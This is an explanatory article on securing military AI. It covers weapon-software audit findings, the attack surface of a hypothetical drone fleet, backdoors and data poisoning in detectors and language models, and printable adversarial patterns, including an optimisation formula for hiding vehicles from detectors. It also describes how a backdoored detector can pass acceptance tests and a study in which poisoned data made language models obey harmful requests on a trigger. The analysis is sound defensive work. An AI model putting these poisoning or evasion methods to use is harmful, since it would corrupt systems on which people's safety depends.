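# Security by design for AI in weapons and other military systems

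## What AI does in military systems and why its security is different

Security by design for military AI means setting security requirements before building a system and applying them at every later stage, from data collection and training through manufacture, testing, use and disposal, rather than adding protection once the system is finished. The subject draws on weapon cybersecurity, which deals with the software inside aircraft, missiles and ships, and on research into how people can deliberately make trained models fail. A trained model is software that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The numbers it learns from those examples, called weights, determine how it behaves.

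### What armed forces use AI for

*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues), a survey from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, lists command, intelligence, logistics, training and office support alongside autonomy as military uses of AI, and notes that many of these uses involve no weapon or lethal force. An AI-enabled weapon system is a weapon in which a trained model performs a function such as finding, identifying, tracking or engaging targets. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions to a commander but does not itself release a weapon.

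In 2026, BAE Systems Bofors and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems demonstrated on-board target recognition in a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and waits for a target before it strikes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone located possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive in under 320 seconds, without needing a communications link. A pilot stood by as a failsafe. People had also set limits on the drone's choice of target, which relied on a map a human had drawn, as Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The demonstration came before any NATO order. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones are already used in combat, and the defence ministry says that strikes with them have risen tenfold this year, as Defense Daily's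 *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports.

Navigation software matters most when an enemy jams satellite signals or the control link. In trials that the Ukrainian ministry ran with Brave1, the country's defence technology accelerator, each small drone had to fly two kilometres under autonomous guidance and detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that an on-board computer compares the camera's picture with preloaded images and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to steer towards the match. Another expert in the article warns that errors can occur over a flight of 200 kilometres, and that the drone could then endanger friendly forces or civilians.

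Surveillance produces more footage than analysts can watch. The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 so that models could pick out objects of interest in drone video. Decision-support software helps commanders more directly. Ukraine's Delta platform combines data from drones, satellites, sensors and human sources into one live picture of the battlefield. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* attributes Delta's quick improvement to close work between soldiers and civilian programmers. Such software can work without a trained model, but models are a natural addition to it.

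Militaries have adopted language models mostly for office work. In 2024, the US Air Force opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on an unclassified network, to its staff. Such a tool can do damage without launching a weapon, for instance by showing users information above their clearance.

### What there is to protect

Specialists divide the aims of security into three properties. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office, gives the usual definitions. Confidentiality limits information and access to authorised users and purposes. Integrity means that no unauthorised user modifies or deletes information. Availability means that authorised users can get the information and services they need. If a drone has a target detector, an enemy breaks confidentiality by copying the detector's weights, integrity by altering them,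 and availability by jamming the drone's control link.

Trained models fit this scheme imperfectly because an enemy can make them fail without entering the system or changing anything in it. Much of what is new about AI security comes from such attacks. Suppose an enemy paints a pattern on a truck and the detector mistakes the truck for a bus. The camera has delivered an accurate picture of a misleading object, so integrity in GAO's sense is intact, but the weapon has still failed.

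Security also differs from reliability. A weapon is unreliable if it fails without anyone trying to make it fail, as when mud on the lens causes the detector to mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle. It is insecure if an adversary can cause the same mistake on purpose. The two failures may look identical, but ruling them out takes different evidence. Testers can estimate the rate of accidental failures by sampling ordinary conditions, so a detector that gets 98 of 100 representative images right should keep erring at about the same rate while conditions stay representative. That estimate does not hold against an adversary, who will look for the conditions that caused the two errors and try to recreate them every time.

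Unreliable equipment also makes attacks harder to notice. In one test that GAO read about, testers simulated an attack by rebooting a weapon system. The operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

Securing a model is a smaller job than securing the system around it. A detector that resists every painted pattern is no help if an attacker can replace it through the update server. The article on defence-critical contexts makes this point, and also says that AI security differs from ordinary IT security because AI systems may learn and change their behaviour without human intervention. That is true of some systems, but many models in the field have fixed weights and change only when somebody installs new ones.

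### The record of ordinary weapon software

Weapon software had security problems before it included trained models, and GAO's 2018 review documents their extent. From July 2017 to October 2018, the auditors read cybersecurity test reports on selected weapon systems that the Department of Defense had assessed between 2012 and 2017. They also reviewed the department's policies and interviewed test organisations, the National Security Agency and nine major program offices. They chose the nine offices to cover every service, so the interviews provide examples rather than a statistical sample.

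Nearly every major program that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could stop its mission. A two-person team needed one hour to get into a weapon system and one day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that such timings mean little, since a determined adversary could spend months or years. Several systems still used the default passwords of commercial software, which anyone can look up online. One team worked unnoticed for weeks. On another system the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. One program had fixed 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from its previous assessment, and the testers got in through the ones that remained.

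GAO concluded that the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, one team had only 41 hours, and the tests that GAO reviewed didn't cover counterfeit parts. But programs may have fixed some of the known vulnerabilities before fielding the systems. Outsiders can't check, because GAO withheld the systems' names for secrecy.

GAO traced weak cybersecurity in weapon systems to the fact that, until around 2014, many programs began with no high-level cybersecurity requirement. Program offices then tried to avoid cybersecurity tests by arguing that they had no requirement to meet. By the time anyone examined a system's security, the design was fixed, and adding security late is harder and costs more than designing it in.

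GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that weapon programs were doing more cybersecurity testing during development, but three of the five programs it examined had still awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Contractors are obliged to meet only the requirements in their contracts. In 2022, the Army issued guidance on adding these requirements. Navy officials told GAO in May 2026 that they expect to finish guidance for the Navy and Marine Corps by the end of fiscal year 2028.

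GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, reports that fewer major programs completed key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant program milestone than a year earlier. Of 19 programs on a rapid acquisition route, 4 had completed or planned the recommended assessments before moving to their next stage, compared with 3 of 12 the previous year. These figures measure the timing of assessments against guidance that the department has since replaced, not how many weapons are vulnerable today. But late assessments leave little time or money to fix the faults they find, which was the complaint in 2018.

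### An example fleet and its attack surface

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 loitering munitions helps show what a trained model adds. Each munition has a camera, an on-board target detector, a datalink to an operator, and a way to receive software updates. Before launch, the operator sets a search area and a permitted type of target. If the link drops, the munition can finish the attack alone. All 1,000 detectors have the same weights, which change only through an update.

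The attack surface of this fleet is every point at which an adversary can influence it or extract something from it. Such points exist from years before the first flight until after the last one.

| Stage | What an adversary could reach | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Images and labels that the developer collects or buys | Integrity of everything the detector learns |
| Outside models and code | A ready-made model or software library from a supplier | Integrity, before the developer's own work begins |
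| Manufacture | Chips, boards, cameras and the tools that load the software | Integrity of the hardware, confidentiality of the weights |
| Storage and maintenance | Ports, test equipment and people with physical access | All three properties |
| Flight, through the camera | Anything the enemy can place in view | Correct behaviour, with no intrusion at all |
| Flight, through the datalink | Radio signals that the enemy can jam, imitate or overhear | Availability first, then integrity and confidentiality |
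| Updates | The server, the keys and the staff that release new weights | Integrity of all 1,000 munitions at once |
| Loss and capture | Wreckage, or a munition that landed intact | Confidentiality of weights, keys and mission data |
| Disposal | Scrapped boards, old laptops and archived training data | Confidentiality, long after retirement |

Most of these rows would apply to any guided weapon. Some officials told GAO in 2018 that their weapons were safer than other systems because they had no direct internet connection, and GAO replied that attackers could also get in through radio and radar receivers. The rows for the training data, the outside model and the camera are important because the system uses a trained model.

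### The case for stricter norms, tested

The EU's AI Act will oblige providers of high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but most military applications fall outside the Act. In Europe at least, civilian AI therefore has firmer written rules than military AI. People could give five reasons why military AI should have the stricter norms, and some are better than others.

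Armed forces face foreign states with well-funded units that study weapon systems in order to undermine them. GAO's testers had only days or weeks to imitate opponents who have years. Banks and power companies face state hackers too, so this is a difference of degree, though a large one in wartime. Ordinary weapon software faces the same threat, but the detector also gives the enemy a way to attack without hacking, since the enemy on the ground decides what the camera will see.

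The risk of killing people justifies security norms that rise with what a military AI system can do, but not a single high standard for everything a defence ministry buys. That risk is a strong reason for strictness, but only a weak reason to treat military software as a separate class, because cars, airliners and medical devices can also kill people when they fail, as can missiles with no AI in them. Nor does every military system carry that risk. A model that schedules truck repairs deserves roughly the care that a commercial one gets, unless someone can use it to reach a more dangerous system.

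The enemy can also capture military AI. A munition that misses or runs out of power may land on the enemy's side in working order. Physical access can make a system much easier to attack. One weapon system in GAO's review kept out remote attackers satisfactorily but failed against people who could get near it. Armies have always had to plan for captured radios and missiles, but AI adds a new problem because each of the 1,000 munitions carries a full copy of the detector, which the enemy can study at leisure to find out what fools it. This reason applies less widely than the others, since software in a guarded headquarters is much harder to capture.

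Operators have little time to correct errors during a mission, and repairs between missions are slow. The Swedish demonstration took just over five minutes from start to strike, which leaves a supervisor few chances to step in, and none if the link is down. Officials of one program told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months, and some deployed systems can only receive one when they return to a particular location. Those problems concerned conventional software. A faulty detector is probably harder to fix, because engineers can seldom find a wrong line and correct it. They have to gather new data, retrain the model, and test all of it again. Faster updates help, and Scaleout aims to provide them by having devices train locally and share model updates. But a channel that can change the weights on every drone within a day is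 also a very attractive target for attackers.

Simple arithmetic shows why the last reason, one flaw copied to every unit, matters. Suppose each munition in the example fleet has a 2 percent chance of failing, independently of the rest. A commander who launches all 1,000 should expect about 20 failures, give or take four or five, and can send a few extra to make up for them. Now suppose there is instead a 2 percent chance that the enemy has found a pattern that defeats the detector on every copy. The average is still 20 failures, but now either none of the munitions fail or, with 2 percent probability, all of them fail on the same day, and spares would not help because they would have the same flaw.

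Real cases will be less extreme, since light, distance and angle differ from one attack to the next, and a pattern that works on one munition may fail on another. Ordinary software has the same weakness, because identical code contains identical bugs. Identical copies are also easier to fix, since one good update repairs all 1,000. I would still rank this reason above the others for a large fleet of cheap drones, because the plan depends on having many drones and a shared flaw can defeat many of them at once.

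None of the five reasons is unique to AI. Together they support holding a military model to at least the same security standard as the weapon or headquarters it serves, with extra work on the training data, the camera and the slow process of repairing the model.

### Testing AI as a weapon

Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a Deputy Chief of the Indian Army Staff, took a similar position at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He asked for the law to require human control, with a clear list of the functions that AI may assist, those in which it may recommend, and those that must remain human decisions. He also wanted armed forces to test AI-enabled systems as they test weapons. "After all, an AI-enabled system is not a software, it's a weapon," he said, according to The Indian Express' *India must institutionalise human control over AI systems for military use* (2026).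 He gave the example of a model trained on clear satellite images in a laboratory and then used on a real battlefield. According to Rediff's *AI in Defence*, he also called for these systems to undergo the same certification and red teaming (testing by people who act as the adversary) as weapons, and asked how a commander can trust the data that goes into them.

The argument is strongest where it extends beyond weapons in the narrow sense. Shinghal included decision support and described a commander who follows a machine's 90 percent accurate recommendation, turns out to be wrong, and can blame the machine. If a recommendation leads to a strike, the people under it are no better off because the software didn't release the weapon. Applying the same rule to every staff chatbot would be expensive and hard to justify.

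He lists smoke, mud and deception together as battlefield problems. Smoke and mud are reliability problems that better training images can help with. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes a US Army laboratory that trains its models on targets in a range of environments, so that the models can spot hidden or camouflaged targets in degraded conditions. The laboratory also uses soldiers' feedback to refine the models. An enemy who uses deception, however, will adapt to whatever the new images contain.

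"The same rigour" is a demanding standard for whether a munition flies and hits its target, but historically it has been a poor one for whether somebody else can get into it. The weapons in GAO's 2018 review were going through weapon testing when two people took control of one in a day. Testers would learn a good deal about the reliability of the 1,000 example munitions by firing twenty of them at unaltered vehicles on a clear range, but they would not have examined the training data, the update server or the captured munition.

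## Corrupted training data and compromised models from suppliers

Many people could tamper with the example fleet's detector before the factory loads it into the munitions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) states that developers rely heavily on public datasets and on models trained by other organisations, and that no single organisation can fully check all of that material. TrojAI was a research programme on tampering with AI models, run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

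Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a painted symbol. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the data, manipulating the training process or editing the model's weights.

### From collected images to a delivered detector

The developer of the example munition might need 50,000 images of vehicles, some from its own drones and the rest from data vendors and public websites. Anyone who sells or posts those images can alter them. Large public datasets are sometimes spread over many web domains, some of which expire. Reese and colleagues describe a tactic, presented by the researcher Will Pearce in 2023, in which an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces the files there, and developers who still trust the address download them. An enemy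 can also corrupt images by parking marked vehicles where it expects a drone to film them. Retraining on battlefield footage gives it more chances to do this.

Labellers draw a box around each vehicle in an image and name its type. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, cite research in which wrong labels alone planted a backdoor. A dishonest labeller could therefore plant one without editing any images.

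The developer will probably build the detector from a base model that somebody else has already trained on a large general dataset. It can then fine-tune this model, which means continuing the training with its own 50,000 images. The publisher of the base model, or an intruder on the site that hosts it, could have put a backdoor in it. The security company Wiz found weaknesses on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, that let its researchers access other users' models.

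A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face in early 2024. The models exploited a file format that can run code when someone loads the model, and similar files were still appearing a year later. Software libraries can carry malware too. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to Python's public package index. It had the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the installation tool gave priority to the public copy. The package stole user names and system files. Code with that much access to a training machine could probably have changed the training data as well.

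The developer's own staff have the easiest access. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by altering code, though few details are public.

Before delivery, engineers compress the detector to fit the small computer on the munition, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram cite studies, some of them on object detectors, in which this compression itself activates the hidden behaviour. A laboratory that tests only the full-size model would approve a different model from the one installed on the munition.

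A model's weights arrive with configuration files and with wrapper code that prepares its input and processes its output. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed the output of fifteen language and vision-language systems by altering only these files. A detector has similar settings, such as the confidence level below which the software ignores a detection. Chips and circuit boards also carry supplier risks.

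### Lower accuracy everywhere, or failure on cue

An attacker can reduce a vehicle detector's overall accuracy by swapping the labels on many training images, so that tractors are labelled as armoured vehicles and armoured vehicles as tractors. The detector then makes mistakes on ordinary images and scores poorly in routine tests. The developer loses time and money and may never learn that the mislabelling was deliberate, but the weapon doesn't reach troops in that state unless the damage is slight.

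*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) observes that most early research on poisoning studied this general kind of damage, and it studies backdoors instead. In its example, a face recognition system identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as a person of the attacker's choice. A different pair has no effect. The attacker adds only a few examples to the training data, without knowing the model or the rest of the data.

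A backdoor can leave a model's general accuracy almost intact. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors on the examples. If every vehicle with a yellow diamond on its roof has the label "no vehicle", the model can fit those examples by learning to output "no vehicle" whenever the diamond appears. The other images contain no diamond, so training on them doesn't correct this rule, and the rule doesn't cause errors on them.

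*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a very simple data poisoning attack. The experimenters put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training images and gave all those images the same false label. They needed two test sets, one of unaltered images and one with the square added. A buyer has only the unaltered set, because only the attacker knows about the square.

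### How a backdoored detector passes its acceptance test

Suppose the armed force will accept the munition's detector if it finds at least 90 percent of the vehicles in 2,000 test images, each showing one vehicle. A clean detector finds 1,840, or 92 percent. Someone at the supplier has trained another version to ignore any vehicle with a yellow diamond on its roof. No test image contains the diamond, so this version also finds about 1,840 vehicles and passes. In war, the enemy paints yellow diamonds on the roofs of its vehicles, and the detector finds perhaps 3 percent of those vehicles.

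A few diamonds in the test set would hardly change the result. If 10 of the 2,000 vehicles carried one, the backdoored detector would miss about nine vehicles that the clean one finds. Its total would fall to 1,831, or 91.6 percent, still a pass. Chance typically moves the total by about 12 from one set of 2,000 images to another. To discover the backdoor, the testers would have to look through the failures and notice that several of the missed vehicles had the same mark.

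Experiments on real detectors come close to this example. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors on a standard collection of everyday photographs so that they would not report any object carrying a small patch. They measured general performance by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects how well a detector finds objects, places boxes around them and names them.

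| Detector | Score when clean | Score with backdoor | Objects with the patch that vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 38.0 | 97% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 36.1 | 98% |
| DINO | 50.4 | 44.4 | 98% |

Two of the detectors lost about one point, and DINO lost six. A developer with a clean copy of DINO would notice that drop, but a buyer who receives only the backdoored version has no clean copy to compare it with, and its score of 44.4 is still higher than the clean scores of the other two. The same technique could also change an object's label instead of hiding the object, with a success rate above 97 percent on all three detectors. On the munition, the detector could then report a marked bus as an armoured vehicle.

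These results depend on the attacker controlling the training itself. Dunnett and colleagues consider this realistic because developers often rent outside computing services or start from outside weights. They found that poisoning the data alone was unreliable. One older data-poisoning method hid 29 percent of the marked objects from FCOS and 44 percent from Faster R-CNN, and it also ruined Faster R-CNN's general score. But it hid 98 percent from DINO while lowering that detector's general score by about nine points. For the munition, whoever runs the training or supplies the base model is therefore probably a bigger danger than a few bad images from the web, though how much bigger depends on the type of detector.

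The trigger also has to work outdoors. A patch edited into an image file often works less well in the real world, as *CIS-BA* (2025) notes, although it also cites a demonstration with a T-shirt as the trigger. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes backdoors in models that classify satellite images, including a method that changes the training images in ways people can't see. Such changes suit an attacker who can edit image files, but an enemy on the ground needs a mark that a camera can still pick up despite distance, glare and an awkward angle. Research on detectors is also newer than research on simple image classifiers, partly because a detector has to locate objects as well as name them, according to *DETOUR* (2026). The published success rates are a reason to check the munition's detector, but they don't predict how often a painted diamond would hide a vehicle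 from a moving drone.

### How few documents can poison a language model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether a very large training set dilutes the effect of poisoned samples on language models. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

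The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so larger models received more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

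Poisoning worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion used to train the largest model. If an attacker had needed to poison a fixed share of the data, the largest model would have required about 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers trained a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

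The study's backdoor made models write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and harder ones may need more examples. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text weakened the backdoor. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion weights. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

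Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit to an attack first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This reasoning is reasonable for a company that trains its own models, but a military that buys finished weights can inspect only the model, so it has only part of the defender's advantage.

The figure of 250 doesn't apply to the munition's detector, which learns from images and boxes. But the study undermines the assumption that a huge clean dataset makes a little poison harmless. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to use software tools and found a sharp threshold. With about 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 made the trigger work about 1 percent of the time, and 100 made it work 97 percent of the time. Filtering out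 some of the poison can therefore stop an attack completely or have almost no effect, and the defender won't know where the threshold lies.

### What the defences catch

Reese and colleagues say that tests of models from public repositories have not found coordinated attacks with hidden triggers (backdoors) on widely deployed systems. The malicious model files and the torchtriton package, by contrast, were real attacks. A force with little time should therefore begin with ordinary software checks, such as refusing model files that can run code. Undiscovered backdoors may still exist, because current scanners miss some kinds and a state that had planted one in a weapon would have good reason to save it for a war.

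**Provenance records** show where data, a model or a component came from and who has changed it. A developer can use them to exclude doubtful sources, and to trace the damage if a source turns out to be bad. They don't show whether the content is sound. For example, if the enemy paints a diamond on a truck to corrupt the training data and the developer's own drone films it, the record will correctly list a trusted source even though the enemy has manipulated what the image shows.

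**Signatures** let recipients detect later changes to a file. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Fingerprints for each image would also reveal images swapped through expired domains, if they were computed before the swap. But if a publisher unknowingly signs a poisoned dataset, the signature is still valid. The signature also has to cover everything that affects the output. Arif and colleagues point out that developers often sign weights and program files but leave configuration files and wrapper code unprotected.

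**Lists of components** are most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If a researcher finds a backdoor in a popular base model, a force with good lists can quickly identify every weapon that uses it. A list can't reveal a problem that nobody has reported. It also needs to record each component's fingerprint and download source, which would have exposed the malicious torchtriton package even though it had the right name.

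**Scanning the training data** worked badly in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, who ran four safety filters over datasets that they had poisoned directly. At best, a filter caught 8 percent of the poisoned examples in a dataset, and it also flagged 52 percent of the clean ones, many of them because they contained addresses and credit card numbers. A filter that looks for harmful content is also unlikely to detect a mislabeled picture of a truck.

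**Scanning the finished model** has worked better. One method, trigger inversion, searches for a small patch that changes the model's output on many images. Such a patch may be the trigger for a backdoor. ODSCAN, a scanner from the TrojAI programme, was tested on 594 object detectors, of which 290 had backdoors. It classified 94 percent correctly on average, compared with 61 percent for scanners adapted from image classification.

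Backdoors are probably much rarer on the market than in that test, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 available detectors have a backdoor, and that the scanner misclassifies 6 percent of clean and backdoored detectors alike. It would flag about nine of the backdoored detectors and 59 of the clean ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. A clean result is more reliable, because fewer than one in 1,000 of the detectors that pass would have a backdoor.

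That holds only for the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same output. Clean models also have accidental weaknesses that look like backdoors, because they learn false shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. In one TrojAI test on language models, four scanners had perfect scores until they were tried on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, where the result fell in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing. An attacker who needs to save only some of his vehicles might accept a less reliable trigger to lower the risk of discovery.

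**Retraining on trusted data** often leaves the backdoor in place. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned compromised models on thousands of clean examples, and the trigger still worked more than 90 percent of the time on one set of tasks and every time on the other. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the model makes no error that training could correct. The researchers had poisoned between 25 and 50 percent of the data to plant these backdoors, which may have made them unusually persistent. Souly and colleagues used far less poisoned data and found that their backdoor faded. A buyer still can't assume that retraining has removed a backdoor, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

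Training from scratch avoids anything hidden in a base model, but it needs many more images, and the detector's security then depends on whether those images are clean. A cheaper precaution for the example fleet would be to give half of the 1,000 munitions a detector from a different supplier, so that one trigger is less likely to defeat them all. This helps only if the two suppliers used different base models and bought different images, and the force has to pay to test and update both detectors.

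### Whether domestic models are safer

India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) plans to build its own language model for cyber defence, partly to avoid these risks. According to Indian Defense News' *India’s DRDO Develops Indigenous AI For Cyber Defence And Military Security*, which relays a report by News18, the model would have 30 to 70 billion weights and would look for software vulnerabilities, analyse malware and suggest repairs. It would run on networks with no outside connection, and its weights, training data and logs would stay on equipment that the defence establishment controls. Officials say this should protect it against backdoors, poisoning and dependence on foreign computing, and senior DRDO officials have repeatedly said India can't rely on foreign models for critical military work. Similar concerns led to the US ban on certain foreign AI.

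The argument for India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) running the training itself is strong when the supplier is the threat. A foreign government may be able to order a company to alter a model or hand over its customers' data, and a buyer abroad has little power to investigate. If DRDO runs the training, it can keep the records, vet its staff and repeat part of the work when something looks wrong. Keeping the logs in India also prevents a foreign provider from learning which weaknesses India is looking for.

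But training a model domestically does not make its data clean. At the ratio of 20 tokens per weight that Souly and colleagues used, a model with 30 to 70 billion weights needs 600 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens. No ministry has that much text of its own on software and malware, so most would have to come from the public web, where foreign attackers can also publish. If DRDO instead starts from an existing open model, it inherits whatever that model contains, and the same is true of open-source libraries. Reese and colleagues warn that keeping models on an organisation's own premises does not guarantee security, because intruders and insiders can still alter the data or the weights.

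Cutting the network connection helps less against backdoors than against theft. A backdoor needs only its trigger in the input to activate, and this model's input would include malware written by enemies. An analyst who copies a suspicious file onto the isolated system for examination might copy the trigger with it.

Nationality is therefore a good reason to reject a supplier that a hostile government can command, but all other suppliers still need checks. It matters more whether the force can see the training data, identify the base model and repeat the training. If an Indian company fine-tunes an undisclosed foreign model and delivers only the weights, the army can check less than it could if a foreign developer published both the data and the training code.

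## Deceiving a weapon's sensors on the battlefield

An enemy can deceive a detector that nobody has tampered with by using an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gets it wrong. On a battlefield, the enemy alters the input by placing a pattern or object in front of the camera. A yellow diamond, by contrast, hides a vehicle only if somebody planted that trigger while training the detector.

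### How a pattern changes a detection score

YOLOv3, an older detector that still appears in many experiments, divides an image into grids and outputs several candidate boxes for every cell. Each box has an objectness score between 0 and 1, the model's confidence that the box contains an object. The software discards boxes below a threshold and merges boxes that overlap. If the threshold is 0.5, the software lists a truck with a score of 0.9 as a possible target but discards one with a score of 0.3, even if a person could see it clearly in the image.

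An attacker can lower the score with much the same calculation that engineers use for training. In training, the software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the score. He then shifts the pixels in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats the process many times. A single pixel has almost no influence, but a pattern contains thousands of them. If each of 1,000 pixels lowered the score by 0.0006 and the effects added up, the truck's score would drop from 0.9 to 0.3.

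An enemy on the ground can't edit the munition's video. He has to print or paint the pattern without knowing exactly how the camera will film it, so researchers optimise one pattern over many simulated views. In simplified form, they choose the pattern p that makes this sum as small as possible:

E( S(x, t(p)) ) + a·N(p) + b·V(p)

- x is a photograph of a scene that contains the vehicle.
- t is a random set of viewing conditions, such as distance, angle, brightness and camera noise, and t(p) is the pattern as it would look under them.
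- S is the highest score that the detector gives once the pattern is in the photograph.
- E is the average over all the photographs and viewing conditions.
- N is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.
- V is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring points, which are hard to print and which a distant camera blurs.
- a and b set how much the two penalties count.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used a sum of this kind to hide cars. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, represented the physical limits more directly. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to learn what their printer could produce, and blurred the pattern during optimisation to mimic the view from a camera at altitude.

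Because the sum contains an average, a pattern can do well on it and still fail in some conditions. Suppose the truck scores 0.1 at three distances and 0.9 at a fourth. The average is only 0.3, but the munition finds the truck as soon as it reaches the fourth distance. Whether the pattern works also depends on whether the attacker guessed the right range of conditions.

An attacker who wants to create a false target maximises the score instead. He could try to make a bus score as an armoured vehicle, or an empty patch of ground score as a bus.

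### Older ways to deceive a weapon

Armies deceived sensors long before sensors used trained models. Most of the older methods require some knowledge of the sensor or radio, but none requires knowledge of a model.

| Method | What the enemy does | Knowledge of the model | Effect on a human observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Sets up something that resembles a real target | None | Often deceives people too |
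| Camouflage | Makes a vehicle blend into its surroundings | None | Often deceives people too |
| Jamming | Drowns a radio signal in noise | None | The operator usually notices the loss |
| False navigation signals | Transmits imitation satellite signals so that the receiver calculates a wrong position | None | The operator may notice nothing |
| Adversarial pattern | Displays a pattern computed to change the model's score | The model itself, or one that behaves like it | A person can usually still see the vehicle |

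These methods can also make a perfectly accurate detector dangerous. If false navigation signals shift the munition's position by five kilometres, it may search the wrong area and correctly identify an armoured vehicle that belongs to its own side. Improving the detector would not prevent that. A better defence is to check the satellite position against another source, such as the terrain below.

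Decoys can fool a detector because it learns to recognize vehicles by their appearance. Even an accurate detector should therefore give a realistic inflatable tank a high score. Each munition that attacks a decoy is lost, so a cheap decoy can be worthwhile even if it attracts only a few.

Adversarial patterns are becoming harder to distinguish from camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes patterns made of angular patches in ordinary camouflage colours. The researchers tested the patterns on the clothes of computer-generated people. On a scale from 0 to 1, a detector's average precision was 0.70 with the patches in random positions and 0.26 with optimised positions. The colours were the same in both cases, so the drop of 0.44 measures what optimisation adds to camouflage. Changing the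 colours largely removed this effect, which suggests that fading, dirt or poor printing could remove it too. The researchers did not test real clothing.

### Field trials with printed patterns

Du and colleagues ran one of the first trials with real cars. They trained YOLOv3 on overhead images and assumed the attacker knew everything about it. One pattern was a sheet about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. Another was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. The researchers filmed a street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

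In the street, cars with the roof pattern kept between 20 and 34 percent of their normal average score. In the car park, the blue car kept 21 percent, the grey one 51 percent and the white one 75 percent. The blue car stood in shade and the other two in sun, so the difference may be due to colour, light or both. If the threshold were 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would drop below it with 34 percent of its score, but would stay above it with 75 percent, at about 0.68.

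Some of the drop may have come from covering the roof, regardless of the pattern. In tests that digitally added roof patterns to images of the street, optimised patterns cut the scores by 71 percent and random ones by 29 percent. For the car park, the figures were 88 and 51 percent. The outdoor trial had no such comparison because it used only optimised patterns.

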